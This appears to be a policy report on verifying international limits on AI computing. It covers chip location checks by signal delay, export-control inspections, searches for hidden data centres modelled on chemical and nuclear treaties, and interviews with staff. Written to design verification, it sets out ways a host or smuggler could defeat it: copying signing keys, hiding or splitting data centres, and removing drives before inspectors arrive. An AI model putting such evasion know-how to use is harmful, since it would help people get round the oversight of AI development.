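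Looser time limits are often enough. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply in 10 milliseconds would rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is a harder case because it is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A reply would have to reach a server there within 0.9 milliseconds to show that the chip was outside China.

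Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026). The method is unlikely ever to confirm a street address. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A chip could therefore move to another data centre in the same city undetected.

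### What a fast reply proves

A fast reply proves that the signing key was within the calculated distance at the time, but it proves that the chip was there too only if nobody has copied the key. A smuggler who extracted the keys could put them on a small computer in Singapore, which would answer every challenge on time while the chips ran in Shenzhen.

Extracting a key is much harder for a smuggling ring than for a state with its own chip laboratories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware for governing AI should be tamper-evident, because complete protection is unrealistic. But signs of tampering are useful only if an inspector eventually looks at the chip.

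The chip could also move just after a check. Frequent challenges deal with this and require little network traffic, since challenging 100,000 chips every hour takes only 28 messages a second. A switched-off or disconnected chip is a bigger problem because it doesn't reply. It may be on its way to China, in a storeroom or on a secure network. The rules would have to set how long an owner may leave a chip unresponsive before someone inspects it in person.

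Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using a chip, or for what. A data centre in Malaysia could rent all its chips to a Chinese company over the internet and pass every location check. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that overseas data centres now need a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. An H100 scores about 15,800 on the usual American scale, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. To enforce it, officials need customer records and a way to check them. Nvidia reportedly now demands customer lists from neoclouds, firms that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power.

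### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025 gave exporters 180 days to equip their most advanced chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It also required them to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place or someone tampered with it. A later version, which Huizenga (2026) drafted as an amendment to the annual defence bill, would first have the government assess which mechanisms would work.

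Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft Act would accept inspections of facilities, statements from companies or location signals, so it does not necessarily require signal-delay checks. These options offer very different levels of assurance. A company's statement provides little if the company is itself smuggling chips, so the Act's reliability will depend heavily on which options the Commerce Department accepts from which buyers.

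By 9 December 2026 the Act was in the House's final version of the defence bill, and The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips in data centres, a small share of the millions in use. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it estimates location from signal delay and from data that the servers report about themselves.

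Nvidia will also continue its own visits to customers. These visits can't replace the government's because a seller has a commercial reason not to find violations, as did the auditors in Gujarat who were paid by the polluting plants.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* reports that since January 2026 the US government has considered licences for certain advanced chips case by case, with conditions on security and testing. Somebody still has to check that buyers meet a condition to keep the chips secure. November's remote access rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS could therefore make consent to inspection a condition of sale.

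### Objections from chip makers and from China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Trade associations also want proof that the technology works on a global scale before the law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls this a catch-22 because the associations oppose the deployment that would supply the proof.

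Fleet Intelligence has weakened the claim that location checks are infeasible, since Nvidia itself now plans to require something similar. So far, though, only willing customers have used the tool, and smugglers would try to defeat it.

Security is a more substantial concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification would give attackers new ways into chips and the systems that depend on them. Any added software carries some risk, but a program that can only sign a number gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that can accept commands or shut the chip down. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that chips already report their temperature and power use, so a location check would be a small addition.

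Sellers worry about delay. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, says that honest customers in Malaysia now face a new layer of compliance and that the rules risk "vilifying an entire region". He would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. Companies that make location technology say much the same in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, although they would profit from the law.

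China's government objects to tracking as a threat to its security. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Publishing the code can answer part of this objection, and Fleet Intelligence is open source. But outsiders can't easily inspect the chip itself, and Beijing has little reason to trust an American company's assurances. The objection matters most for licensed sales to China, which Beijing can block. It matters less for chips in Malaysia or Singapore, where the host government may want to keep its access to American hardware.

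### Using remote checks to choose which sites to visit

Visits cost far more than signals. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that BIS requested $151.9 million to hire 290 agents and at least 40 more officers abroad. That is about $460,000 a person. If an officer costs that much and makes between 65 and 150 checks a year, each check costs roughly $3,000 to $7,000. The figure of 65 is the average if 25 officers shared the 1,620 checks that embassy staff made in 2025.

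| | Signal-delay check | End-use visit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very low per check, once the servers and software are in place | Roughly $3,000 to $7,000 |
| Coverage | Every chip with the software, as often as hourly | 1,840 checks in 2025, for all kinds of goods |
| Intrusiveness | Discloses an approximate location and that the chip is on | Officers enter the building, with the host government's consent |
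| Ways to fail | Copied keys, silent chips, slow networks | Fake hardware, advance warning, refusal, removal after the visit |

The two methods fail in different ways, so they work better together. Consider 500 foreign data centres, of which ten have secretly sent their chips elsewhere, and a budget of 50 visits a year. Assume that an officer who visits one of the ten always notices. If BIS chooses sites at random, it can expect to find one:

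10 × 50 ÷ 500 = 1

Now suppose BIS runs location checks first. Nine of the ten sites fail or stop answering, and so do 5 percent of the 490 honest sites because of network faults. Officers can visit all of these roughly 34 suspicious sites and find nine of the ten. The tenth site has copied its keys and passes every remote check. If BIS spends its remaining 16 visits at random on the other 466 sites, it has about a 3 percent chance of finding the tenth.

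This combination should catch schemes like the Super Micro one. An empty dummy server cannot sign a challenge, and the real servers in China would have answered too slowly or not at all. Officers would then have arrived knowing which machines to open. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly argues that location checks would let BIS concentrate its limited staff on smuggling.

Visits can also improve the remote checks. An officer who has just confirmed that a chip is genuine can time its reply and record a baseline for that site. If the chip normally replies in 0.6 milliseconds and later takes 5, it may have moved, or the operator may have changed the network, and BIS can ask which. BIS could also require more frequent location checks from any buyer whose last visit ended with an unverified result.

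## Looking for undeclared data centres

End-use visits start from a recorded sale, and baseline inspections start from the host's declaration. Neither would lead an inspector to a data centre that the host had built in secret, so a treaty also needs a way to find sites that aren't on any list, as the IAEA learned in Iraq.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections. During the 1980s, inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the IAEA had no routine right to enter. The main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, drew its electricity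 through buried cables from a substation several kilometres away, so from above it seemed to have no large power supply. In June 1991, inspectors photographed lorries carrying the programme's giant magnets away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, which states may accept on top of their ordinary inspection agreements. States that accept it must declare much more, including research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol does not give them an unlimited right to search. At an undeclared location, they start with environmental samples and may look further only if the samples don't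 resolve the question.

Sampling would be little use for AI. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, but a training run leaves waste heat, an electricity bill and files that the host can erase. An AI version of the protocol would have to rely more on wider declarations, perhaps covering large electricity connections, stores of spare chips and orders for cooling equipment.

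### How large a hidden site has to be

The smallest hidden site that matters depends on the limit it could break. The table below assumes 2 kilowatts per chip and uses MIRI's estimate of an H100's speed. The last column gives MIRI's rough judgements from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the site |
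|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 20 megawatts | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 2 megawatts | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 200 kilowatts | 4 months | 32 years | May be quite difficult below this size |

A host would need about 3,200 hidden chips, drawing more than 6 megawatts, to break a limit of 10^26 FLOP within a year. Breaking MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take only 32 chips, which would fit in a single rack and use less electricity than a supermarket. With a stricter limit, inspectors therefore have to look for smaller sites, which are harder to find. MIRI concedes that its threshold of 16 chips would be challenging to enforce and says it chose that number partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce.

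Better algorithms would make the search harder every year. MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, about 370 chips could do what 10,000 do today. Agencies that could probably find a site with 10,000 chips might miss one that small. This is one reason MIRI would restrict research on algorithms as well as hardware.

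### How a suspicion forms

A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial images can show details smaller than a metre, enough to identify specialised cooling units or the movement of computing equipment. Infrared images can reveal the heat even if the host has disguised the building. Steelworks also give off heat, so an analyst would look for a building that uses a lot of power but ships no products.

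Electricity records can support a suspicion that a building is an undeclared data centre. An agency that knows how much energy the building uses can estimate how much computing it could do. But the host country won't hand over the records of a secret site, so a rival would have to steal grid data or measure activity on the grid. Economists have similarly questioned China's growth figures by comparing them with the country's energy use. Wasil and colleagues think such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

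If records show that a country has bought more chips than its declared sites contain, the rest must be somewhere else. But small errors in the records can hide a large site. In a country with a million chips, a 1 percent error is 10,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in four months. Wasil and colleagues would also look for unusual payments to chip suppliers, since smuggled chips may be missing from customs records but still have to be bought.

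Informants can supply a building's address and explain what it is for. They include the electricians and builders who worked there and the engineers who run it. MIRI's draft treaty would protect informants from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. It also suggests that governments interview technicians who know how to build data centres.

A host can counter each of these methods. Wasil and colleagues mention building underground, pumping heat into a large body of water, placing the data centre inside a power station, buying through shell companies and using older chips. But a host would have to combine several of these countermeasures, and each involves more people who could reveal the site.

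Splitting the hidden chips among many buildings may help the host more. Suppose intelligence agencies would find a 10,000-chip site nine times out of ten, but a 1,000-chip site only one time in ten. With ten small sites, the chance that agencies find at least one is:

1 − 0.9^10 = 65 percent

The host would probably lose only one or two of the ten sites and could keep using the rest. Its main difficulty is that the sites have to exchange data to train a single model. They might also share suppliers and staff, so finding one site could lead investigators to the others. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for several months, and few proposals offer a convincing way to find a hundred chips.

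### The procedure for a challenge inspection

Satellite images can justify a suspicion, but someone usually has to enter the building to confirm it or rule it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed procedure for this. Its article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member state ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory. The request must name the site, describe the suspected violation and include the information behind the suspicion.

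The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the council's members, or 31 of 41, vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the deadlines for a site that the host has not declared:

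| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country | The OPCW tells the host which site they will inspect |
| Within 12 hours of their arrival | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours | The host brings the inspectors to the perimeter |
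| Within 108 hours | The host lets them inside |
| Up to 84 hours of inspection | The inspectors leave, unless the host agrees to a longer stay |

Most of the delay comes from arguments about the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. The host may propose a different line as long as it encloses the whole requested area. The two sides then have up to 72 hours at the site to agree, after which the host's line becomes final. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits, search departing vehicles and take samples outside the perimeter. Once inside, they work under managed access, which lets the host cover sensitive equipment if it makes every reasonable effort to address their concern in another way.

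Even with the minimum notice, a host that used all the time allowed could keep inspectors out for five days after being notified. In that time, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could complete four training runs of 10^24 FLOP, and its staff could erase the disks. Removing the chips would be riskier, because the host would have only about 24 hours to take away 200 racks, at 50 chips per rack, before it had to start recording departing vehicles. But the treaty does not let inspectors search people or private cars leaving the site. This matters little for a chemical weapons plant, but a data centre's staff could carry out the model weights on a drive or chips in a bag.

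The rules require much faster access to many declared plants, where the host must bring inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours and let them in after a briefing of no more than three hours. An AI treaty would need to require access at least this fast at undeclared sites, where a host is most likely to have something to remove.

### Why no state has requested one

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The clearest test came in Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 after an attack with the nerve agent sarin. By 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks and doubts about whether Syria had declared all its weapons. Member states still did not request a challenge inspection, according to *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019). Trapp, who worked for the OPCW for 13 years, thinks they feared the political risks. A badly conducted inspection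 could also have damaged the procedure.

The voting rule can't explain why states are reluctant to request inspections. When the Executive Council approved the plan to destroy Syria's weapons, it told the OPCW to inspect any further site that a member state identified, unless the Director-General thought this unwarranted or the parties settled the matter by consultation. The council had no power to stop such an inspection. According to Trapp, no state used this procedure either.

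The OPCW instead set up two special missions with the Syrian government's consent. This let investigators start work, but the member states had not negotiated the missions' terms. The work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and critics could accuse the missions of bias and poor procedure.

In April 2018, the United States and its allies responded to another reported chemical attack with airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection. Russia would have needed 30 other votes to block the request. But Syria could have refused to let the inspectors in, or cleaned the site before they arrived.

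An accuser has other reasons to hesitate. It has to share evidence that may reveal how its spies work. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can present itself as innocent. If the council decides that the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay for the inspection. An accuser with secrets may also fear that the other state will request an inspection in return.

The inspectorate also has to be ready. The convention lets a state check beforehand whether the OPCW could act at once. That might have been in doubt in November 2026. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. An AI inspectorate that relied on contributions from the states it might have to inspect would be open to the same pressure.

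### Would automatic triggers help?

Drafters have usually given challenge inspections to international bodies. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, found that these bodies conduct nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the Uppsala database, but only 21 percent of all mechanisms. The sample is small, but the preference makes sense because neutral findings are harder to dismiss, although someone must still be willing to send the inspectors.

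The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose for AI would deal with this directly, because no state would have to make an accusation. The Syrian case supports their proposal, since states held back even when the council could not overrule them.

But the trigger would work less well for hidden sites than for declared ones. Of the data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues would collect, the voluntary readings and patterns of cloud use come mainly from data centres that the inspectorate already knows about. Only electricity and chip export records are likely to reveal an unknown building, and these also produce false alarms. Suppose the inspectorate monitors 5,000 large electricity users in one country, and each month one in 1,000 sets off an alarm for an innocent reason, such as a new production line. If every alarm led to an inspection, there would be 60 unnecessary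 inspections a year. It would be sensible for the inspectorate to request an explanation automatically and send inspectors only if the answer was unsatisfactory.

A trigger also can't force the host government to let inspectors in. The government might even find it easier to refuse an inspection triggered by an algorithm than one requested by another state, because it would not be openly defying that state.

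### The quota dispute of 1963

Frequent inspections take up the host's time and expose its secrets, so a treaty may limit how many it has to accept. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each visit would have reassured the United States but also given it a chance to spy, so the Soviet Union wanted fewer. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so agreeing on a number might not have been enough.

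The value of a quota depends on how many suspicious events the inspectors have to choose from. Suppose instruments recorded 100 ambiguous tremors a year, one of which was a secret test:

| | 3 inspections | 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ambiguous tremors | 3 percent chance of inspecting the test | 7 percent |
| 10 ambiguous tremors | 30 percent | 70 percent |

In this example, better seismographs would have improved the odds far more than four extra inspections. The same is true for AI. Suppose an inspectorate can make 20 inspections a year and has 200 suspicious buildings, with no way to rank them. It has a 10 percent chance of visiting the one that houses an undeclared data centre that year. If it can use satellite images and power records to narrow the list to 40, the chance rises to 50 percent.

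A quota also gives the host a reason to create false alarms. The host could put noisy cooling units on an empty warehouse and let its rival waste an inspection there. One remedy is to count an inspection against the quota only if the host answered earlier questions fully and honestly.

### Searching an area for a secret test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 sets no yearly quota, but it requires a vote in favour of each inspection. A member state can base its request on its own intelligence, readings from the treaty's monitoring network, or both. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the network at 337 facilities. Since the members share these readings, a member can make its case without exposing its spies. An AI treaty could get some of the same benefit from a shared record of chip shipments.

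The treaty's Executive Council then has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members must approve. The inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They can fly over the area and search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, with a possible 70-day extension. They start with methods such as listening for aftershocks and measuring radiation, and can drill only after a further vote. Because the treaty is not in force, inspectors have practised these procedures only in exercises.

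A search of this kind would suit cases where chip records narrowed the location to a region but not to a building. Inspectors could fly over an industrial district with an infrared camera, look for unexplained heat and then ask to enter a few buildings. They would have more time than nuclear inspectors looking for traces of an underground explosion, which fade within days or weeks, because a data centre's walls, cables and cooling plant would remain. They would still have to act fast to find out what the chips had been computing.

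### The rules in the draft superintelligence treaty

MIRI's draft treaty borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention but sets shorter deadlines. A state that suspects another can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days rather than the convention's ten. If the state that asked isn't satisfied, it can request a challenge inspection. The treaty's own analysts can also bring evidence to the Executive Council, so an inspection doesn't always require one state to accuse another publicly.

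Once the council approved an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials from other member states could watch the site and search any people or vehicles leaving it, so staff could not carry drives out in their pockets, as they could under the convention. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent the host from using this rule to delay an inspection. No member would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

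| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to block an inspection | 31 of 41 members vote against | 22 of 51 members withhold approval | Either the United States or China objects |
| Speed | Access up to five days after minimum notice | Arrival within six days of the request | Access within 24 hours of approval |
| Area | One site | Up to 1,000 square kilometres | One site |
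| Length | Up to 84 hours | Up to 130 days | Not specified |
| Yearly limit | None | None | 20 in each member's territory |

The first row shows how much harder it would be to start an inspection under MIRI's draft. The American and Chinese vetoes would do the least damage in a search for hidden sites in other countries, because both powers might want those sites found. To find hidden sites on each other's territory, they would have to rely mainly on intelligence. The draft therefore forbids members from interfering with one another's satellites and other national technical means, or using deliberate concealment to defeat them.

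### What an unsuccessful search can show

Inspectors may find a hidden data centre, but they can't prove that a country has none. An opponent of the treaty can always point to a building that nobody has searched. Daley warns that domestic critics can use this doubt to demand ever more access.

A common argument is that treaty verification only needs to catch violations large enough to matter. In 1988, when the US Senate was considering the INF Treaty, the American arms control adviser Paul Nitze argued that verification was effective if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. By this standard, inspectors don't have to find every chip.

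An unsuccessful search does provide evidence, and the amount depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a hidden site. It searches and finds nothing. If the search would have found such a site 90 percent of the time, the chance that one exists falls to about 2 percent:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4 percent

If the search would have found the site only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 18 percent. With the detection rates assumed earlier, the first result applies to a site with 10,000 chips and the second to a site with 1,000. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a government could probably accept the second result, because the smaller site would need three years to break the limit and further searches might find it first. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same site would need only 12 days.

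The standard of significance also depends on small violations bringing only small advantages. Daley doubts this holds for AI. Some nuclear treaties worked partly because both sides accepted parity, and a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance. If a modest lead in AI could turn into a lasting monopoly, even a modest hidden site could be decisive. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach. That definition would also determine how small a site the inspectorate must be able to find.

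## Checking people: interviews, identity and witnessed actions

The people who build and use a hidden data centre can lead inspectors to it, and for some commitments people are almost the only source of evidence. The clearest case is a ban on certain kinds of AI research, because a researcher can test an idea on a handful of chips, too few for a satellite or power meter to detect.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. At MIRI's rate, eight H100s would do that much computation in a day and a half, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone own up to 16 without monitoring. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, so a secret project would eventually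 want larger tests, which are easier to detect, but it might have most of its results by then.

Skilled people are scarcer than small groups of chips. The notes to MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate how many people an inspectorate might have to track. The last column below assumes that interviewers work in pairs, and that each pair sees two people a day and spends 100 days a year in the field.

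| Group | Estimated size | Interviewers needed to see everyone once a year |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to the leading models | Hundreds (taken here as 500) | 5 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 50 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | 10,000 |

The first two groups are manageable. The last would need a hundred times as many interviewers as the OPCW has inspectors.

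### The draft treaty's rules on research

MIRI's draft would restrict four kinds of research: better or much cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that would escape monitoring, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Officials in a Research Controls division would sort restricted work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which members could not fund, teach, publish or host.

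MIRI's reason is that better methods undermine a limit on computing. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. But the boundary would be hard to police. A technique invented to read X-rays more efficiently may also make a general-purpose model cheaper to train, and an interviewer would have to decide whether the researcher had known that.

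Each member state would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could also interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, and the interviewee's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. The division could track where such people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research to make them less tempted to sell their skills.

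Scher, who co-wrote the draft, has since listed 28 ways to check such a ban. One of the cheapest is a regular statement, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that their organisation is doing no restricted research. American law already makes chief executives certify their company's accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher concedes that signatures would not stop a highly competent cheat. Organisations could also register their research plans in advance, which would make it harder to pass off a violation as an accident.

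### Interviews and a safe place to talk

Inspectors can learn something from an interview even if nobody confesses. They might ask three engineers separately how long a training run took, why it stopped in the second week and who restarted it. The answers should broadly agree if the engineers took part, because they would not each have to invent the same details to support a cover story. The interviewer needs enough technical training to know what to ask and which answers are implausible. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview site staff.

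The chance that interviews will reveal a violation depends more on candour than on the number of interviews. Suppose 10 of a company's 300 engineers know about a violation, and inspectors interview 60 engineers at random. The inspectors have about a 90 percent chance of interviewing at least one who knows. But if each of the ten has only a 10 percent chance of revealing the violation when questioned, the inspectors have an 18 percent chance of learning about it.

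Whistleblowers tell inspectors deliberately, but they need a way to do it. Encrypted messages offer little protection if the host is filming the employee's screen or has tampered with the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular visits in person:

1. The host sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectorate has secured. Every visit lasts the same time, so that a whistleblower does not stand out.
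2. The host loads its declarations onto a computer there. The inspectorate can take a hash to confirm that they match the declarations it received elsewhere.
3. The employee reads the parts about their own work. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen.
4. The employee tells the inspectorate whether the declarations are accurate, and answers only questions that both sides have agreed on.

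An employee can expose a false declaration this way without knowing that anyone has broken the rules. For example, an engineer who spent three months on a training run would notice if the host had declared only three weeks.

Money might encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft leaves rewards out, partly because governments might see them as paying their citizens to defect. Rewards also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the report.

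Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes in less than a year. The governments would hold the interviews in neutral places and guarantee the interviewees' safety.

### How many people can keep a secret

Personnel methods rely on the difficulty of getting a large group to stay silent. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. Baker and colleagues give these figures but don't calculate how likely a leak would be. The simplest way is to assume that each of n people has the same chance p of talking in a given year, and that each decides independently:

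chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| People who know | Each has a 1 percent chance of talking | Each has a 0.1 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| 100 | 63 percent | 10 percent |
| 287 | 94 percent | 25 percent |
| 1,254 | Over 99.9 percent | 71 percent |

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the same employer selects, pays and perhaps threatens all of these people. Suppose the host has an 80 percent chance of assembling a loyal team, whose members each have a 0.1 percent chance of talking, and a 20 percent chance of ending up with a disaffected one, whose members each have a 4.6 percent chance. The average person still has a 1 percent chance. But the chance of a leak from 287 people falls from 94 percent to 40:

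0.8 × 25 percent + 0.2 × 100 percent = 40 percent

The Soviet biological weapons programme is another reason for caution. It employed tens of thousands of people after the Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning such weapons, yet Western governments learned its true scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Most of the staff knew only their own part of the work, and the state controlled their travel and punished disclosure.

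Harack and colleagues expect a determined state to behave in much the same way. It could keep the secret from anyone inspectors might meet, choose loyal staff, or privately threaten potential whistleblowers and their families. They conclude that whistleblowing can help in settings such as academic research in open societies, but they don't rely on it for armed forces or secret government projects. But Baker and colleagues point out that in a large violation, guards, purchasing staff and chip suppliers would each know something, as well as researchers, and the host would have to keep all of them quiet.

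AI is reducing the number of people who need to know about a secret project. If AI systems do most of the research, the project may need only a few managers and technicians. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The host could remove that training, but somebody would have to do it, and that person could reveal it.

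### What interviews achieved in Iraq

For years after the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, UN inspectors questioned Iraqi scientists, including Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who had led the nuclear work, and Rihab Taha, who had run research on biological weapons. The interviews worked best when inspectors already had evidence to ask about. Trade records showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and officials could not explain where the nutrients had gone. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents.

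The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and spoke to inspectors there. Iraq then admitted it had put biological agents into weapons, and handed over hundreds of thousands of pages it claimed to have found on Kamel's chicken farm. Kamel went home in February 1996 on a promise of pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days.

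When inspections resumed in November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and to help families leave the country. But most scientists insisted on having an Iraqi official (a "minder") present or on recording the conversation. A recording could be as intimidating as a minder, since the government might demand to hear it. On 7 March 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews. Ten had accepted the team's terms, seven of them in the previous week.

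The United States pressed for interviews abroad. Blix was wary, saying the inspectors were not going to abduct anyone or run a defection agency. A scientist who left with a spouse and children might still have parents and cousins in Baghdad. Blix planned to request interviews abroad in March, but the inspectors withdrew before any took place.

Interviews helped settle one important dispute. The US government believed that Iraq had ordered aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA compared design documents, purchase records and samples with what Iraqi engineers told its inspectors, and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. American investigators largely agreed after the war. The engineers could explain why the specifications in the documents kept changing, though their word alone would have persuaded few people.

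Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge programme, kept centrifuge parts and drawings buried in his garden and revealed them only after Saddam's government fell. Other scientists truthfully denied that Iraq still had stockpiles of banned weapons, but many foreign officials did not believe them. A denial is weak evidence when frightened people would give it whether or not it was true. If a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a violation, and 95 percent of guilty interviewees and all innocent ones would deny it, a denial lowers that estimate only to about 19 percent.

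### Making sure people are who they claim to be

An interview is worthless if the host sends an actor in place of a real employee. To detect this, Baker and colleagues propose checking each person's publications and social media, asking questions that someone in that job should be able to answer, and comparing the number of staff presented with the number such work normally requires. Real employees who visit the inspectorate could also report impostors.

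Employers face a similar problem. In July 2024, the security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. He had used a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph, and passed a background check and four video interviews. The company noticed only when malware began loading on the laptop it had sent him. The FBI now advises firms to do as much of their hiring as possible in person.

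An AI treaty could, by analogy, require the same employer's precaution for anyone with access to model weights or monitoring equipment, although Baker and colleagues propose identity checks only for the people inspectors meet. The precaution would stop a remote impostor but not a genuine employee who works for a foreign government.

### Actions that need several people present

To depend less on any one person's honesty, some organisations require several people to act together. Under the US military's two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. In a cryptographic key ceremony, several key holders have to meet before anyone can use a secret key.

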